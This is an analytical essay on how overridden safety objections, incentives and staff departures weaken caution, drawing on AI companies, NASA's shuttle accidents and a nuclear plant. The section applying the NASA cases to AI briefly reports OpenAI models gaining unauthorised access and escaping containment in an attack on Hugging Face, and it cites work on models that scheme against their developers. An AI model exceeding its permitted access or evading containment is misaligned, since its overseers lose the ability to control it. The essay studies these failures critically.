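These are anecdotes, so they don't show how common the problem is. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) also criticises later accounting research for reducing Kerr's "reward system" to incentive pay and neglecting the other ways companies influence behaviour. This matters here because an AI company can reward shipping with promotion, computing power and the chief executive's attention, even if it pays no launch bonus.

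### Two tasks and one working week

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, analyzed what happens when an employee has several tasks and her employer can measure only some of them. In their example, schoolteachers whose pay depends on test results may put more effort into teaching the basic skills on the test and spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the test doesn't measure.

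A small version of the model has an engineer who divides her effort between shipping (*e*₁) and checking (*e*₂). Each unit of shipping brings her a reward of *a* and each unit of checking a reward of *b*, counting praise and prospects as well as money. The effort costs her ½(*e*₁ + *e*₂)², so she chooses the amounts that maximise

*a* × *e*₁ + *b* × *e*₂ − ½(*e*₁ + *e*₂)²

If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.8, she spends all her effort on shipping. She does one unit, which earns her 1, and is 0.5 better off after subtracting 0.5 for the effort. Splitting that unit equally between the two tasks would leave her only 0.4 better off, and only checking would leave her at most 0.32 better off. She spends no time on checking, even though it pays 80% as much as shipping, because an hour of either task is equally tiring.

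The company could raise *b*, the reward for checking, to 1, but only if it can tell good checking from bad. If it counts tests or reported problems, the employee might run easy tests and report trivial problems. If the company can't measure checking, Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy is to weaken *a*, the reward for the competing task. When *a* falls to 0.8, she no longer minds which task she does and will divide her time as her manager asks. But her total effort also drops from 1 unit to 0.8, so the company gets less work overall.

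Their most extreme example is a builder who renovates homes. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time but not how much care he takes, and a job done without care is worthless. The best contract then pays a fixed fee with no bonus for speed. This result depends on the assumption that people will do some work without any incentive, because otherwise a fixed fee would buy nothing. The assumption seems reasonable for AI safety staff, many of whom chose the field because they worry about the risks.

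### How an override lowers the reward for checking

No contract states the value of *b*, and for a tester much of it depends on whether leaders act on her results. Suppose *b* includes 0.2 for the satisfaction of careful work and another 0.8 only when leaders act on what she finds. Then *b* = 0.2 + 0.8*p*, where *p* is again her estimate of the chance that leaders will heed her. At the earlier starting value of *p*, 0.75, *b* is 0.8. One override lowers *p* to 0.60 and *b* to 0.68.

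If a company had cut *a* to 0.8 to make room for checking, she would now put all of her effort back into shipping. To undo this, the company would have to cut *a* again, to 0.68, and accept even less work. An executive who overrides his testers therefore increases the amount of work the company must give up to get any checking done.

Real people don't switch so abruptly, partly because mixing tasks is less tiring than doing one all day. Changing the cost to ½(*e*₁² + *e*₂² + *e*₁*e*₂) allows for that. The table keeps *a* at 1 and uses the same sequence of beliefs as the earlier example about speaking up.

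| Overrides seen | *p* | *b* | Effort on shipping | Effort on checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| One | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| Two | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Three | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| Four | 0.375 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

After the first override, the tester does 40% less checking, although nobody has changed her pay or told her to check less. After the fourth, she has stopped looking for problems altogether. Her silence is then even harder to detect than that of a tester who notes concerns but doesn't report them, because her working notes contain no unreported concerns.

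The numbers are invented, and the result depends on how much of *b* comes from leaders' responses. If nearly all of *b* came from professional pride, overrides would hardly affect how carefully she works.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving tasks that are hard to measure to one person and those that are easy to measure to another. A company can then reward shipping strongly without drawing anyone away from checking. This is an economic argument for a separate safety team. They admit that the model oversimplifies by letting the employer group tasks however it likes. A separate team also still needs somebody to act on its findings, and testers who can't switch to shipping can still put in less effort or resign.

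### When the people who object leave

In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman contrasted voice with *exit*, or leaving. Exit can warn an organisation that something is wrong, but it also removes people who would have spoken up. Hirschman described cases in which voice was "fatally weakened" because the most quality-conscious customers or the most valuable members had left.

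Hirschman's best-known case was the Nigerian railway, which performed badly even though it had to compete with trucks. According to The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman*, the businesses with the most reason to complain moved their cargo to trucks. The government owned and subsidised the railway, so its managers didn't care much about the lost revenue. The leaders of an AI company with plenty of investors and job applicants could be similarly unconcerned about losing a few testers.

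Who leaves matters as much as how many people leave. In the earlier example of five testers, only the one who found speaking up easiest was still doing so after six overrides. If she resigns, the company keeps four of its five testers, but none of them still raises objections.

Benjamin Schneider, an organisational psychologist, extended this kind of reasoning to hiring. He argued in 1987 that people are attracted to organisations that suit them, that organisations select people who resemble those already there, and that those who don't fit in leave. *The People Make the Place Complicated* (Jackson and Chung, 2008) describes the predicted result as organisations becoming psychologically more uniform over time.

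Departures can make the effect of one override permanent. In a hypothetical safety department of 40, half the staff are cautious and would recommend a delay after a doubtful test. Ten of the cautious staff resign over an override. If half of their replacements are cautious, the department has 15 cautious people instead of 20. With ordinary turnover of 10% a year, and half of new hires still cautious, closing half of that gap would take almost seven years. But if the department hires people like those who stayed, only a third of the replacements will be cautious, leaving it with about 13 cautious people. If it keeps hiring this way, that number never recovers, even if nobody overrides the department again.

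The evidence for Schneider's theory is mixed. Schneider, Smith and colleagues, in *Personality and organizations*, compared about 13,000 managers from 142 American organisations and found that managers in the same organisation tended to have similar personalities. That fits the theory, but it doesn't show that departures caused the similarity, and personality is not the same as willingness to delay a launch. *Do People Make the Place* studied people with job offers from the same two organisations. Those who chose one differed from those who chose the other in just one of the needs measured, the need for achievement, which gave the theory only weak support.

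Jackson and Chung add that apparent effects of personality may come from people's occupations. Product managers and safety researchers, for example, might clash because they compete for resources and status. If so, some of the difference between cautious and impatient staff would come from their jobs, and a product manager who moved to the safety team could become more cautious.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, estimated that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work. By that August only about 16 remained, he told Goldman (2024) in *Exodus at OpenAI*. He described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up", although he could not speak for everyone's reasons. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous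 debate about the risks was crucial.

The count comes from a single critic, and some of the remaining staff had moved to teams where they could do similar work. Many prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, thought fears about AGI were overblown. If they were right, OpenAI lost less than it would appear from the count. Schneider's theory also applies to the people who left, since a team recruited from those who fear AGI could become uniform too.

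Kokotajlo thought that majority opinion and staff incentives both shaped which views seemed reasonable inside the company. He was not surprised that AI companies concluded that winning the race to AGI would be good for humanity. Staff who stay may sincerely believe this, which would make the norm harder to change than if they were just keeping quiet.

### OpenAI's changing safety teams

OpenAI has repeatedly disbanded or moved the teams in which cautious staff worked. It dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders had resigned and the team had not received all the computing power it was promised. The company told Bloomberg that it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its research. It disbanded the AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. According to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*,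 the Mission Alignment team lasted 16 months, until February 2026, and its leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist". OpenAI told TechCrunch that the change was a routine reorganisation.

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one executive, Mia Glaese, with the new title of vice-president of research and safety. The head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". Critics said that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a product.

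The disputed change to the Preparedness team came at the end of that month. The team's work went to senior staff in existing teams. The Next Web reports that the company described the change as streamlining, ahead of an expected stock-market listing, and that nobody appeared to have lost a job. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the team for about five months, moved to work on AI systems that improve themselves.

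Chen's argument is partly persuasive, because testers who join a project early can influence a model's design, while those who first see it a week before launch can only object. The Next Web points out that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings and forget them. Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for separate jobs doesn't account for these benefits of working together.

But the merger makes one executive responsible for both shipping and checking. Glaese now has roughly the same problem as the engineer in the model, with one task whose results are easy to see and another whose results are not. She may handle it well, but if she decides against a safety concern, the conflict can end inside her department before any other executive hears of it. The chief executive may then have no recommendation to override.

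A young researcher who sees safety teams form and disband may decide that joining one is a poor route to promotion. She could also notice that Glaese's larger job includes safety and that Saachi Jain rose to lead the safety teams, and conclude that research is now the best route.

None of this proves that OpenAI reorganised its teams to silence anyone. In early August, after the reported break-up of Preparedness, the company slowed work on its next model because of its cyber capabilities, so decision-makers could still act on a warning under the new arrangement.

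### Shares, listings and exit agreements

Many AI staff hold shares in their employer, so a delay can cost them money even if no manager punishes them for recommending it. Suppose the head of testing has shares worth $2 million. A three-week delay would lower their value by 1%, or $20,000, while a serious failure of the safeguards would lower it by 20%, or $400,000. If the delay would prevent half of that loss, she can expect to gain from it only when the chance that the safeguards are inadequate exceeds 10%. In the earlier example, with $2 billion of possible harm and a $60 million cost of waiting, delay was worthwhile above 6%. Between 6% and 10%, she therefore has a financial reason not to recommend a worthwhile delay.

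Owning shares can also encourage care. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that people look after assets they own, as the owner of a franchised restaurant looks after its long-term value. But a share price reflects only the dangers investors know about, and only the harm the company would have to pay for.

A stock-market listing strengthens some of these effects. OpenAI has filed confidentially for one, according to TNW. Investors publicly reprice a listed company every trading day, and the company has to report results on a schedule. Kerr's list of follies includes managers who hope for long-term growth but reward quarterly earnings. A listing also makes shares much easier to sell, so cautious staff might stay until they can sell theirs and then leave around the same time. Outsiders would struggle to separate their reasons for leaving.

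A stock market listing also has some advantages for safety. A company that misleads its investors about a known risk can face lawsuits, which gives executives a reason to want bad news on record. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, so their directors may weigh the public interest against shareholders' profits. This protects a cautious board, but does less for a tester whose savings are in shares. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The pledge reduces what they gain from a high share price, but a founder who plans to fund good causes with shares still wants them to be worth a lot.

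Competition further raises the reward for shipping, and no single executive controls it. If only one company weakened its launch incentives, it could lose product staff to a rival that hadn't. Leaders can add to the pressure. Before the listing, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT, according to The Next Web. He may not have had safety work in mind, but a tester planning a three-week experiment could reasonably wonder whether it counted as one.

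OpenAI once used shares to influence what people said after they left. In May 2024 Vox reported that the company had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it or mention the promise itself. Those who refused could lose *vested* equity, the shares they had already earned. The head of testing would have risked losing $2 million by refusing.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He wrote that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then reported that he had signed the incorporation documents that gave the company holding the equity broad powers to take shares back. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises.

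The threat could work without OpenAI carrying it out. When a respected tester resigns and explains why, her colleagues and the public learn something about the company's priorities. If she has to keep quiet, her resignation looks like any other career move, and the company stops hearing her objections and faces little embarrassment. Hirschman recalled in a later essay, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, that his original account treated leaving as generally carrying no penalty unless people felt loyal, but leaving was expensive for someone with most of her wealth in one employer's shares.

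### Whether scarce staff can make leaders more cautious

Good AI researchers are hard to replace, so their employers have a reason to listen to them. At least seven researchers left OpenAI for Meta in 2025, and OpenAI hired Scandinaro from Anthropic. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* treats leaving as harmful to both an organization's members and its leaders, who can prevent it by changing their policy. Members who have a say in that policy get a share of the benefit from avoiding a departure.

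In the earlier example, the chief executive thought that a delay would prevent $50 million of expected harm and cost $60 million, so he launched. If overruling his testers would also cost the company $15 million in resignations, he should delay even by his own estimate of the risk. Staff with good offers elsewhere can therefore change decisions without persuading anyone that the risk is greater.

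This works only if the leader knows about the likely resignations before he decides and believes that a delay would prevent them. The people Kokotajlo described left one at a time and without coordination, which gave them little bargaining power. The researchers with the most bargaining power may be those who make models more capable, and they might use it to demand computing resources that the testers need. OpenAI's safety staff were presumably scarce in 2024 too, yet by Kokotajlo's count nearly half of them left.

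If departing staff join a company with a better reputation for safety, that company gains people who will object to a hasty launch. The industry may then have as many cautious researchers as before, but fewer at the companies most likely to need them.

A reputation for caution can also win customers and make regulators less suspicious. This gives leaders a reason to accept safety advice, especially before a stock market listing, when investors look for hidden risks. But outsiders can reward only the caution they can see. OpenAI got public attention for slowing a model in August 2026. Few people outside a company would hear about it if the head of testing asked for three more weeks and got them.

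## How repeated exceptions became normal at NASA

Leaders who override a safety recommendation don't always realise they are doing it. An organisation that has accepted a small fault several times without harm may start to treat it as normal, so that accepting it again looks like following the rules. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance* in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, her 1996 book about the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, and investigators found similar habits behind that accident.

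### Damaged seals, accepted flight by flight

NASA's contractor, Morton Thiokol, built the shuttle's two rocket boosters from steel segments and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings to keep hot gas in. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the contract. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, a 1977 test showed that the joint opened slightly under pressure, although the designers had expected it to close. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. His branch chief signed memos objecting to the design in 1978 and 1979, and the Commission found no reply to either.

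Neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the O-rings in flight. In November 1981, on the shuttle's second flight, gas burned 0.053 inches into one of them. This was the worst damage ever found on a main ring in that type of joint, but nobody reported it at the top-level readiness review for the next flight. A year later, Marshall accepted that the second ring could not be relied on as a backup. The shuttle kept flying, and as more rings came back damaged, NASA and Thiokol increased the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

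In July 1985, after a main O-ring had failed to seal, Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar to flying. He then waived it for six flights in a row. The Rogers Commission found that the senior officials who approved launches knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers. Every project also had to log its anomalies, which should have alerted these officials, but Marshall did not class O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it never logged it.

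By January 1986 the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, but this record was limited evidence of safety. If the true risk of disaster had been 4% per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been 38%. Even a risk of almost 12% per flight is compatible with that record at the usual 95% confidence level. The flights also provided little evidence about conditions they had not encountered, and none had launched with O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C).

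### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at the launch site in Florida would fall below freezing overnight and reach only about 26°F (−3°C) by launch time. Cold rubber is harder and takes longer to seal a gap. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared it to shoving a brick rather than a sponge into a crack.

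Thiokol first raised the problem with Marshall in a call at 5.45 p.m. Judson Lovingood, deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle office, thought Thiokol was recommending a delay and wanted to alert Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme. Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only raising questions and did not contact Aldrich.

In a second call, at 8.45 p.m., Boisjoly presented evidence from the coldest launch so far, in January 1985. Gas had got past the main ring in a joint on each booster and left "jet black" soot. Somebody objected that a launch at 75°F had left soot too. Boisjoly answered that the cold launch had left much more, but he couldn't quantify his concern when others on the call asked him to. He had been trying since October to get data on how well the rings sprang back into shape.

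Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, then recommended that NASA not launch below 53°F, and Joseph Kilminster, who ran the company's booster programme, supported him. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy later said he had objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, and that NASA might have to wait until April to meet it.

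Kilminster asked for five minutes to confer with his colleagues in Utah, but they took about half an hour. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing with sketches and photographs until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager in the room, asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund, Mason and two other managers then decided to recommend the launch.

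Kilminster read out the new recommendation at about 11 p.m. Reinartz asked if anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody answered. Boisjoly wrote in an account published by the Online Ethics Center that the reversal had upset him so much he could not remember hearing the question. This illustrates Morrison and Milliken's warning that managers may take silence for agreement. Half an hour later, Mulloy and Reinartz called Aldrich about the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings.

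### When the engineers had to prove the launch unsafe

At readiness reviews, Thiokol normally had to convince Marshall that the boosters were ready to fly. The burden of proof was reversed during the second call, after Lund had recommended against launching and before Thiokol's private discussion. Marshall's managers rejected his reasoning and asked him to consider theirs. Lund told the Rogers Commission, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and said he had not noticed the change until several days later.

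Thiokol's staff were already looking for proof that the boosters would fail when Mason made his remark about hats, which is often remembered as the turning point. The remark mattered because it took the decision away from the engineers, who could not supply that proof.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, suggested to Boisjoly that nobody could have proved the seals would fail. Five of the seals held the next morning, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong. The engineers argued that cold made a failure more likely, and that nobody knew by how much. The head of testing in the hypothetical AI company had the same problem with her two failures in 40 attempts.

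Hardy had refused to launch over Thiokol's objection, which gave the contractor something close to a veto. Thiokol's managers gave it up when they overrode their engineers and recommended launching, and Marshall's managers could then truthfully say that they had followed their contractor's recommendation.

### Flawed decision or accepted routine

The Rogers Commission blamed a flawed decision-making process. It concluded that the officials who approved the launch would very probably have stopped it if they had known all the facts. In the Commission's view, Marshall's managers tended to keep serious problems to themselves, and Thiokol's managers reversed their position to accommodate a major customer. The schedule added pressure. Boisjoly testified that he felt his managers were under a lot of pressure to launch. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, notes that the Commission's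 interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident.

Vaughan put more weight on the years before the teleconference. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises her argument. She rejected the idea of managers as *amoral calculators*, people who knowingly break a safety rule after weighing the benefits. The managers at NASA and Thiokol were competent and sincerely believed that the launch was safe. They had repeatedly reviewed damaged rings under accepted procedures, and each safe flight seemed to confirm their judgement.

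Some of the testimony to the Commission supports Vaughan. Even after the accident, Mulloy maintained that he had no reason to tell Aldrich about the O-rings, because the launch violated no launch rule and needed no waiver. Hardy thought the call had been much like many earlier discussions about whether a shuttle was ready. Boisjoly, too, had helped explain why flying was acceptable. One chart he showed that evening, from an earlier presentation, gave the reasons for continuing to fly under normal conditions. He also told the Commission that managers had a right to hear an engineer's advice and then decide.

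Other testimony shows that at least some of those involved could see that something unusual was happening, which is harder to fit into an account of people following their usual rules. Lund admitted that the roles had switched. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, warned Mulloy and Reinartz that he would not want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry.

The two accounts overlap, since the Commission also described how NASA and Thiokol had come to tolerate more and more damage. They differ most over what would have happened if the warning had reached top officials. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified after the seven deaths that he would not have launched if he had known that the rings needed to be at 53°F. But the night before the launch, Marshall would probably also have told him that erosion was familiar and that the rings had a large safety margin, which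 might have convinced him.

The Commission's account implies that the remedy is to make sure objections reach the people who decide. That will not be enough if Vaughan was right, because those people may share the assumptions of the managers below them. Her account better explains why the managers were so confident, but the Commission's better explains how a recommendation from almost all the engineers involved could be dropped within a few hours.

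### Overrides that nobody experiences as overrides

On Vaughan's account, the most harmful overrides are the ones nobody recognises, because nobody objects to them and each becomes the basis for the next. In the hypothetical AI company, staff would notice if the chief executive raised the permitted failure rate from 2% to 10% in one day. They might not notice if the company accepted a rate up to a quarter higher at each release than at the one before. After seven releases, the accepted rate could have risen from 2% to about 9.5%. Each time, the head of testing could have compared her result with the previous release, which had caused no known harm, and reasonably found it acceptable.

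This would affect her differently from an open override, because she makes no recommendation to reject. She may still believe that her leaders would listen to her, and say so in a survey. She keeps quiet because she no longer sees a problem, so protecting her from retaliation or giving her an anonymous hotline would not get her to speak up.

These overrides are even easier to miss than quiet ones, which somebody usually knows about. When a limit rises gradually, a new employee or an outside reviewer who looked up the original 2% limit would be more likely to notice the change.

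The change may also become obvious when conditions suddenly get worse, as they did when Thiokol's engineers saw the weather forecast. By then, the managers could point to years of approvals, many of which the engineers had supported. A tester who had signed off on 7.6% would be in a similarly weak position if she objected to 9.5%.

### Columbia and the requests for images

A piece of insulating foam hit the space shuttle Columbia's left wing during its launch on 16 January 2003. Foam had broken off on earlier flights, and NASA had come to regard it mainly as a maintenance problem. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, engineers studying the impact tried through several channels to get images of the wing from military satellites or telescopes. Managers looked for a formal requirement behind the requests, found none, and dropped them. The shuttle broke up as it returned to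 Earth on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

NASA later hired Behavioral Science Technology (BST), a consulting firm, to assess its culture. BST's *Assessment and Plan for Organizational Culture Change at NASA* (2004) cites several examples of poor leadership from the board's report. In one, leaders required people to prove that a problem existed instead of making sure that there was none. The engineers were in an even harder position than those at the Challenger teleconference, because they needed evidence of damage to show that they needed images, and the images were the best way to get that evidence. Better images might not have saved the crew, because any rescue would have been difficult.

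The board concluded that NASA's history and culture had contributed as much to the accident as any technical failure. It criticised NASA for relying on past success instead of sound engineering, and for organisational barriers that had stifled professional disagreement. BST noted that the improvements in NASA's safety climate after Challenger had not become a lasting part of its culture.

The Columbia accident seems to support Vaughan's view that the problem was larger than one badly handled teleconference. But the board's report is not fully independent evidence for her theory, because she helped write it.

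### What NASA's staff said in 2004

BST surveyed NASA's staff in February 2004, about a year after the accident. It compared their answers with those from 222 other organisations that had used the same questionnaire. A percentile of 62 means NASA scored higher than about 62% of those organisations.

| Survey scale | What it measures | NASA's percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching others | Whether staff will speak up to a co-worker about safety | 98 |
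| Reporting | Whether staff report incidents and deviations | 97 |
| Safety climate | How much the organisation seems to value safety | 78 |
| Upward communication | How well safety concerns travel up to managers | 62 |
| Perceived organisational support | Whether the organisation seems to care about its staff | 46 |

Staff were much better at raising safety with each other than with the people above them. Still, upward communication scored above average, and the mean score was about 3.8 out of 5, close to "agree". Government Executive's *Earth to Managers* (2004) reported that workers were still afraid to speak up about safety, a stronger claim than these scores support.

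There was other evidence that some of the staff were afraid. The 2.6% of respondents who did not name their unit scored a quarter of a point lower on average. After group interviews, some people who had said nothing in front of their colleagues stayed behind to talk about barriers to communication, or left notes about them. Fewer than half of NASA's employees completed the survey, and the most fearful may have been among those who didn't. BST did check for bias by comparing the first and last 10% of responses, and found little difference.

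Scores for upward communication also varied within NASA. Kennedy Space Center was at the 88th percentile and headquarters at the 34th, although their raw scores were close, at 3.94 and 3.64. Staff who worked mainly on the shuttle gave the highest score of any programme, 3.95. BST thought this might be because the shuttle programme had focused on communication since the board's report. If so, the survey measured how NASA had responded to the accident more than the conditions that led to it. BST had no earlier results from the same survey for comparison, so its figures cannot show whether dropping the image requests made engineers speak up less.

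Parke and Dismukes (2008) also pointed out that a broad survey scale such as "upward communication" combines many questions, so it helps to describe a general problem but gives people little concrete information about what to change. A NASA manager who learned that her centre was at the 34th percentile would not know whether staff feared punishment, lacked time with their supervisors or had given up after a particular decision.

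NASA's leaders pressured middle managers to change. "If we can't change the people, we'll change out the people," James Jennings, a senior NASA administrator, told Government Executive. The threat showed that NASA was serious, but it also gave managers a reason to hide bad news about their own units.

The results of the reform are unclear. SpaceNews' *BST project leaders discuss their new NASA report/survey* quotes BST's later finding of "solid, measurable progress", but BST was contracted to run the programme it was judging. According to NASA Watch's *NASA Culture Survey*, NASA surveyed its staff again in 2007, and its senior managers concluded in January 2008 that the organisation could still do better on open communication.

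### Applying the NASA cases to AI companies

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are vulnerable to the same drift. They identify four mechanisms in the research on accidents and look for each in AI development. One of these, *structural secrecy*, occurs when the division of work and the chain of command keep information from the people who need it, even if nobody is hiding anything.

| Mechanism | At NASA before Challenger | In AI, according to Barkett and colleagues | Main evidence offered |
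|---|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | A launch that had already slipped several times | Competition between companies and countries puts the burden of proof on those who urge caution | Works on AI races and competition |
| False assurance from past success | Each safe flight made the next approval easier | Each release without catastrophe makes stricter standards harder to argue for | Research on the limits of benchmarks; the Hugging Face attack |
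| Structural secrecy | Warnings did not reach the officials who approved launches | Safety concerns may not reach those who decide on releases | Public resignations of safety researchers |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Safety engineers reported to managers who were under pressure to launch | Companies write, apply and enforce their own safety rules | The companies' own frameworks and research on AI governance |

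The evidence is strongest for the last mechanism, because the companies' public frameworks show that they judge their own models. It is weaker for the claim that the burden of proof has shifted as it did at NASA. Barkett and colleagues support that claim with four works on AI and competition, three of which were published between 2014 and 2018, years before ChatGPT. None of the eight AI cases described earlier includes a record of managers asking staff to prove a model unsafe, although such a conversation could easily stay private.

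The attack on Hugging Face shows that OpenAI's containment failed, but it does not necessarily show that the company had normalised a known fault. NASA's engineers measured the damage to the O-rings, and managers approved flights despite it. OpenAI, by contrast, at first did not notice some of its models' unauthorised access. The ignored emails about monitoring are a closer parallel to NASA's case.

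Kroll and colleagues also argue that, before the Challenger launch, NASA and its contractors failed to put together what different people knew about the safe temperature range. They see a similar failure when AI companies treat a good benchmark score as proof that a product is safe in use. They cite the Challenger engineers' warnings as evidence that dissenters need the power to affect decisions as well as permission to dissent, and one weakness they see in AI companies is safety review without a veto.

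This criticism fits OpenAI better than Google DeepMind, where a general release needs an approved safety case, at least on paper. The teleconference also shows the risk of relying on a veto. Thiokol effectively had one but gave it up within about two hours, because the veto was controlled by managers, who could be persuaded, rather than by engineers.

Kroll and colleagues reject talk of risks from hypothetical future AI, while Barkett and colleagues worry about frontier models that scheme against their developers. Both use the same accidents to support these different concerns, which suggests that the lessons are general, but also that the comparison is easy to adapt.

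### Limits of the comparison

Barkett and colleagues chose Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They acknowledge that these cases can show how the process works but not how often it ends in disaster. Suppose managers across an industry accept 1,000 exceptions and 10 lead to disaster. Someone who studies only the disasters will find that an accepted exception led to each one, although 99% of the exceptions did no visible harm. To learn how dangerous the exceptions were, she would also need to know how often disaster followed when managers refused them.

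Neither paper reports how many overrides ended well. Mulloy testified that his office and others like it dealt with many problems without telling Aldrich. Some of those decisions were probably sound, and referring every one to senior managers might have buried the important warnings. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of normalised deviance in all five industries it covered, including rail and healthcare. This makes it less likely that NASA was unusual, but researchers who set out to study normalised deviance tend to find it.

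Dobbe (2022) notes in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* that accident investigators, working in hindsight, tend to focus on what people did wrong instead of what made sense to them at the time. Vaughan tried to avoid this by reconstructing how the managers saw the evidence. Nobody has yet published a comparable study from inside an AI company.

AI companies also often lack a physical standard. An engineer can measure how far gas has burned into an O-ring and compare that with the ring's thickness. The 2% limit in the hypothetical company is just a number that somebody chose. If the company raises it to 3%, that could be drift or a sensible correction to a limit that was too strict. Barkett and colleagues think poorer measurements increase the danger, since people cannot correct problems they cannot see. That may be true, but poor measurements also make it harder to show that drift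 has happened.

The contrast has exceptions. NASA had no launch rule for the temperature of the joint, which is partly why Mulloy could dismiss 53°F as a new rule. Standards without a physical basis can also drift. Kroll and colleagues describe how a test by Silicon Valley Bank's risk department showed that the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, it sold bonds at a loss, setting off a run on its deposits, and collapsed.

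AI companies know much more about this danger than NASA did in 1986. They employ safety researchers, and several publicly discuss how their own safeguards could fail. Barkett and colleagues accept this as a limit of their comparison, but argue that knowing about drift won't prevent it if the structures that cause it stay in place, though they admit this is hard to verify.

Outsiders could use the companies' published policies to test whether a company is learning or normalising deviance. A company that is learning would change its rules when it gets new information about safety, while one that is normalising deviance would loosen them in response to competition. The changes so far are hard to classify. OpenAI rewrote its rules after the Hugging Face attack, which looks like learning, but it also did so shortly before Astra was due to trigger the old ones. Anthropic loosened its rule on pausing,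 but outsiders cannot tell from the change alone whether it was responding to its rivals or had concluded that the original commitment was unworkable.

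## What happened to speaking up after overrides in nuclear power and aviation

NASA's 2004 survey could not show whether being overruled had made engineers less willing to speak up. In nuclear power, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's commercial reactors, directly inspects whether staff are willing to speak up. It did so for several years at Watts Bar, a Tennessee plant owned by the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal utility.

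### The Watts Bar start-up of November 2015

Water expands as it heats, so operators warming up a reactor have to drain some of it. They watch the level in the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the cooling system at the right pressure. On 11 November 2015, one of Watts Bar's reactors was starting up after maintenance, but workers were still repairing a valve on the normal drain line. The operators could still drain water through the system that cools the reactor during a shutdown, or through a small backup line. The schedule called for a test that would leave them with only the backup.

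The NRC's *Watts Bar Nuclear Plant* (2020), a preliminary account of the agency's investigation, reports that nobody in the control room thought it was a good idea to go ahead before the repair was finished. None of the crew had heated the reactor on the backup line alone or trained for it. The operations director, working in the outage control centre, told the shift manager that he wanted to move on as soon as possible. The shift manager said he wanted to wait for the repair, but gave in when the director challenged him.

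Over the next hour and twenty minutes, the pressurizer went from about 45% full to 79%. At that pace, it would have been full in about 50 more minutes, but the operators reopened the larger drain path and regained control before the high-level alarm went off. Nobody was harmed. The operations director later admitted that going ahead was "not the safest path" and that waiting would have delayed the schedule by six hours at most. That afternoon, the shift manager emailed other senior operators, telling them to "never let anyone talk you into" doing the same.

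The shift manager formally gave the order to go ahead, despite having objected to it. Anyone who looked only at the formal decision would not have seen an override, as with Thiokol's reversed recommendation before the Challenger launch.

The crew had reason to expect this pressure. Many operators reported that senior site managers expected them to show that a planned operation was unsafe or prohibited before stopping or delaying it, according to the NRC's *Tennessee Valley Authority* (2020). At a meeting about that autumn's refuelling outage, an executive said that operators would no longer be able to use their "pocket veto". Attendees described the remark in interviews for the TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Request for Final Action* (2017), which contains a review by outside nuclear consultants.

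Managers also changed a procedure to keep to the schedule. Two days before the start-up, the cooling water was at about 111°F, and the procedure required operators to raise it to at least 135°F before the next step. A manager had the word "raise" changed to "initiate", so operators only had to begin heating. He treated this as an editorial change, which needed less review, and did the required independent review himself. He admitted to the NRC that he had wanted to stay on schedule.

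### How the objection disappeared from the record

The control-room logs contained no record of the uncontrolled rise in the water level. Staff entered it in the plant's problem-tracking system only after the NRC began inspecting the event in mid-December.

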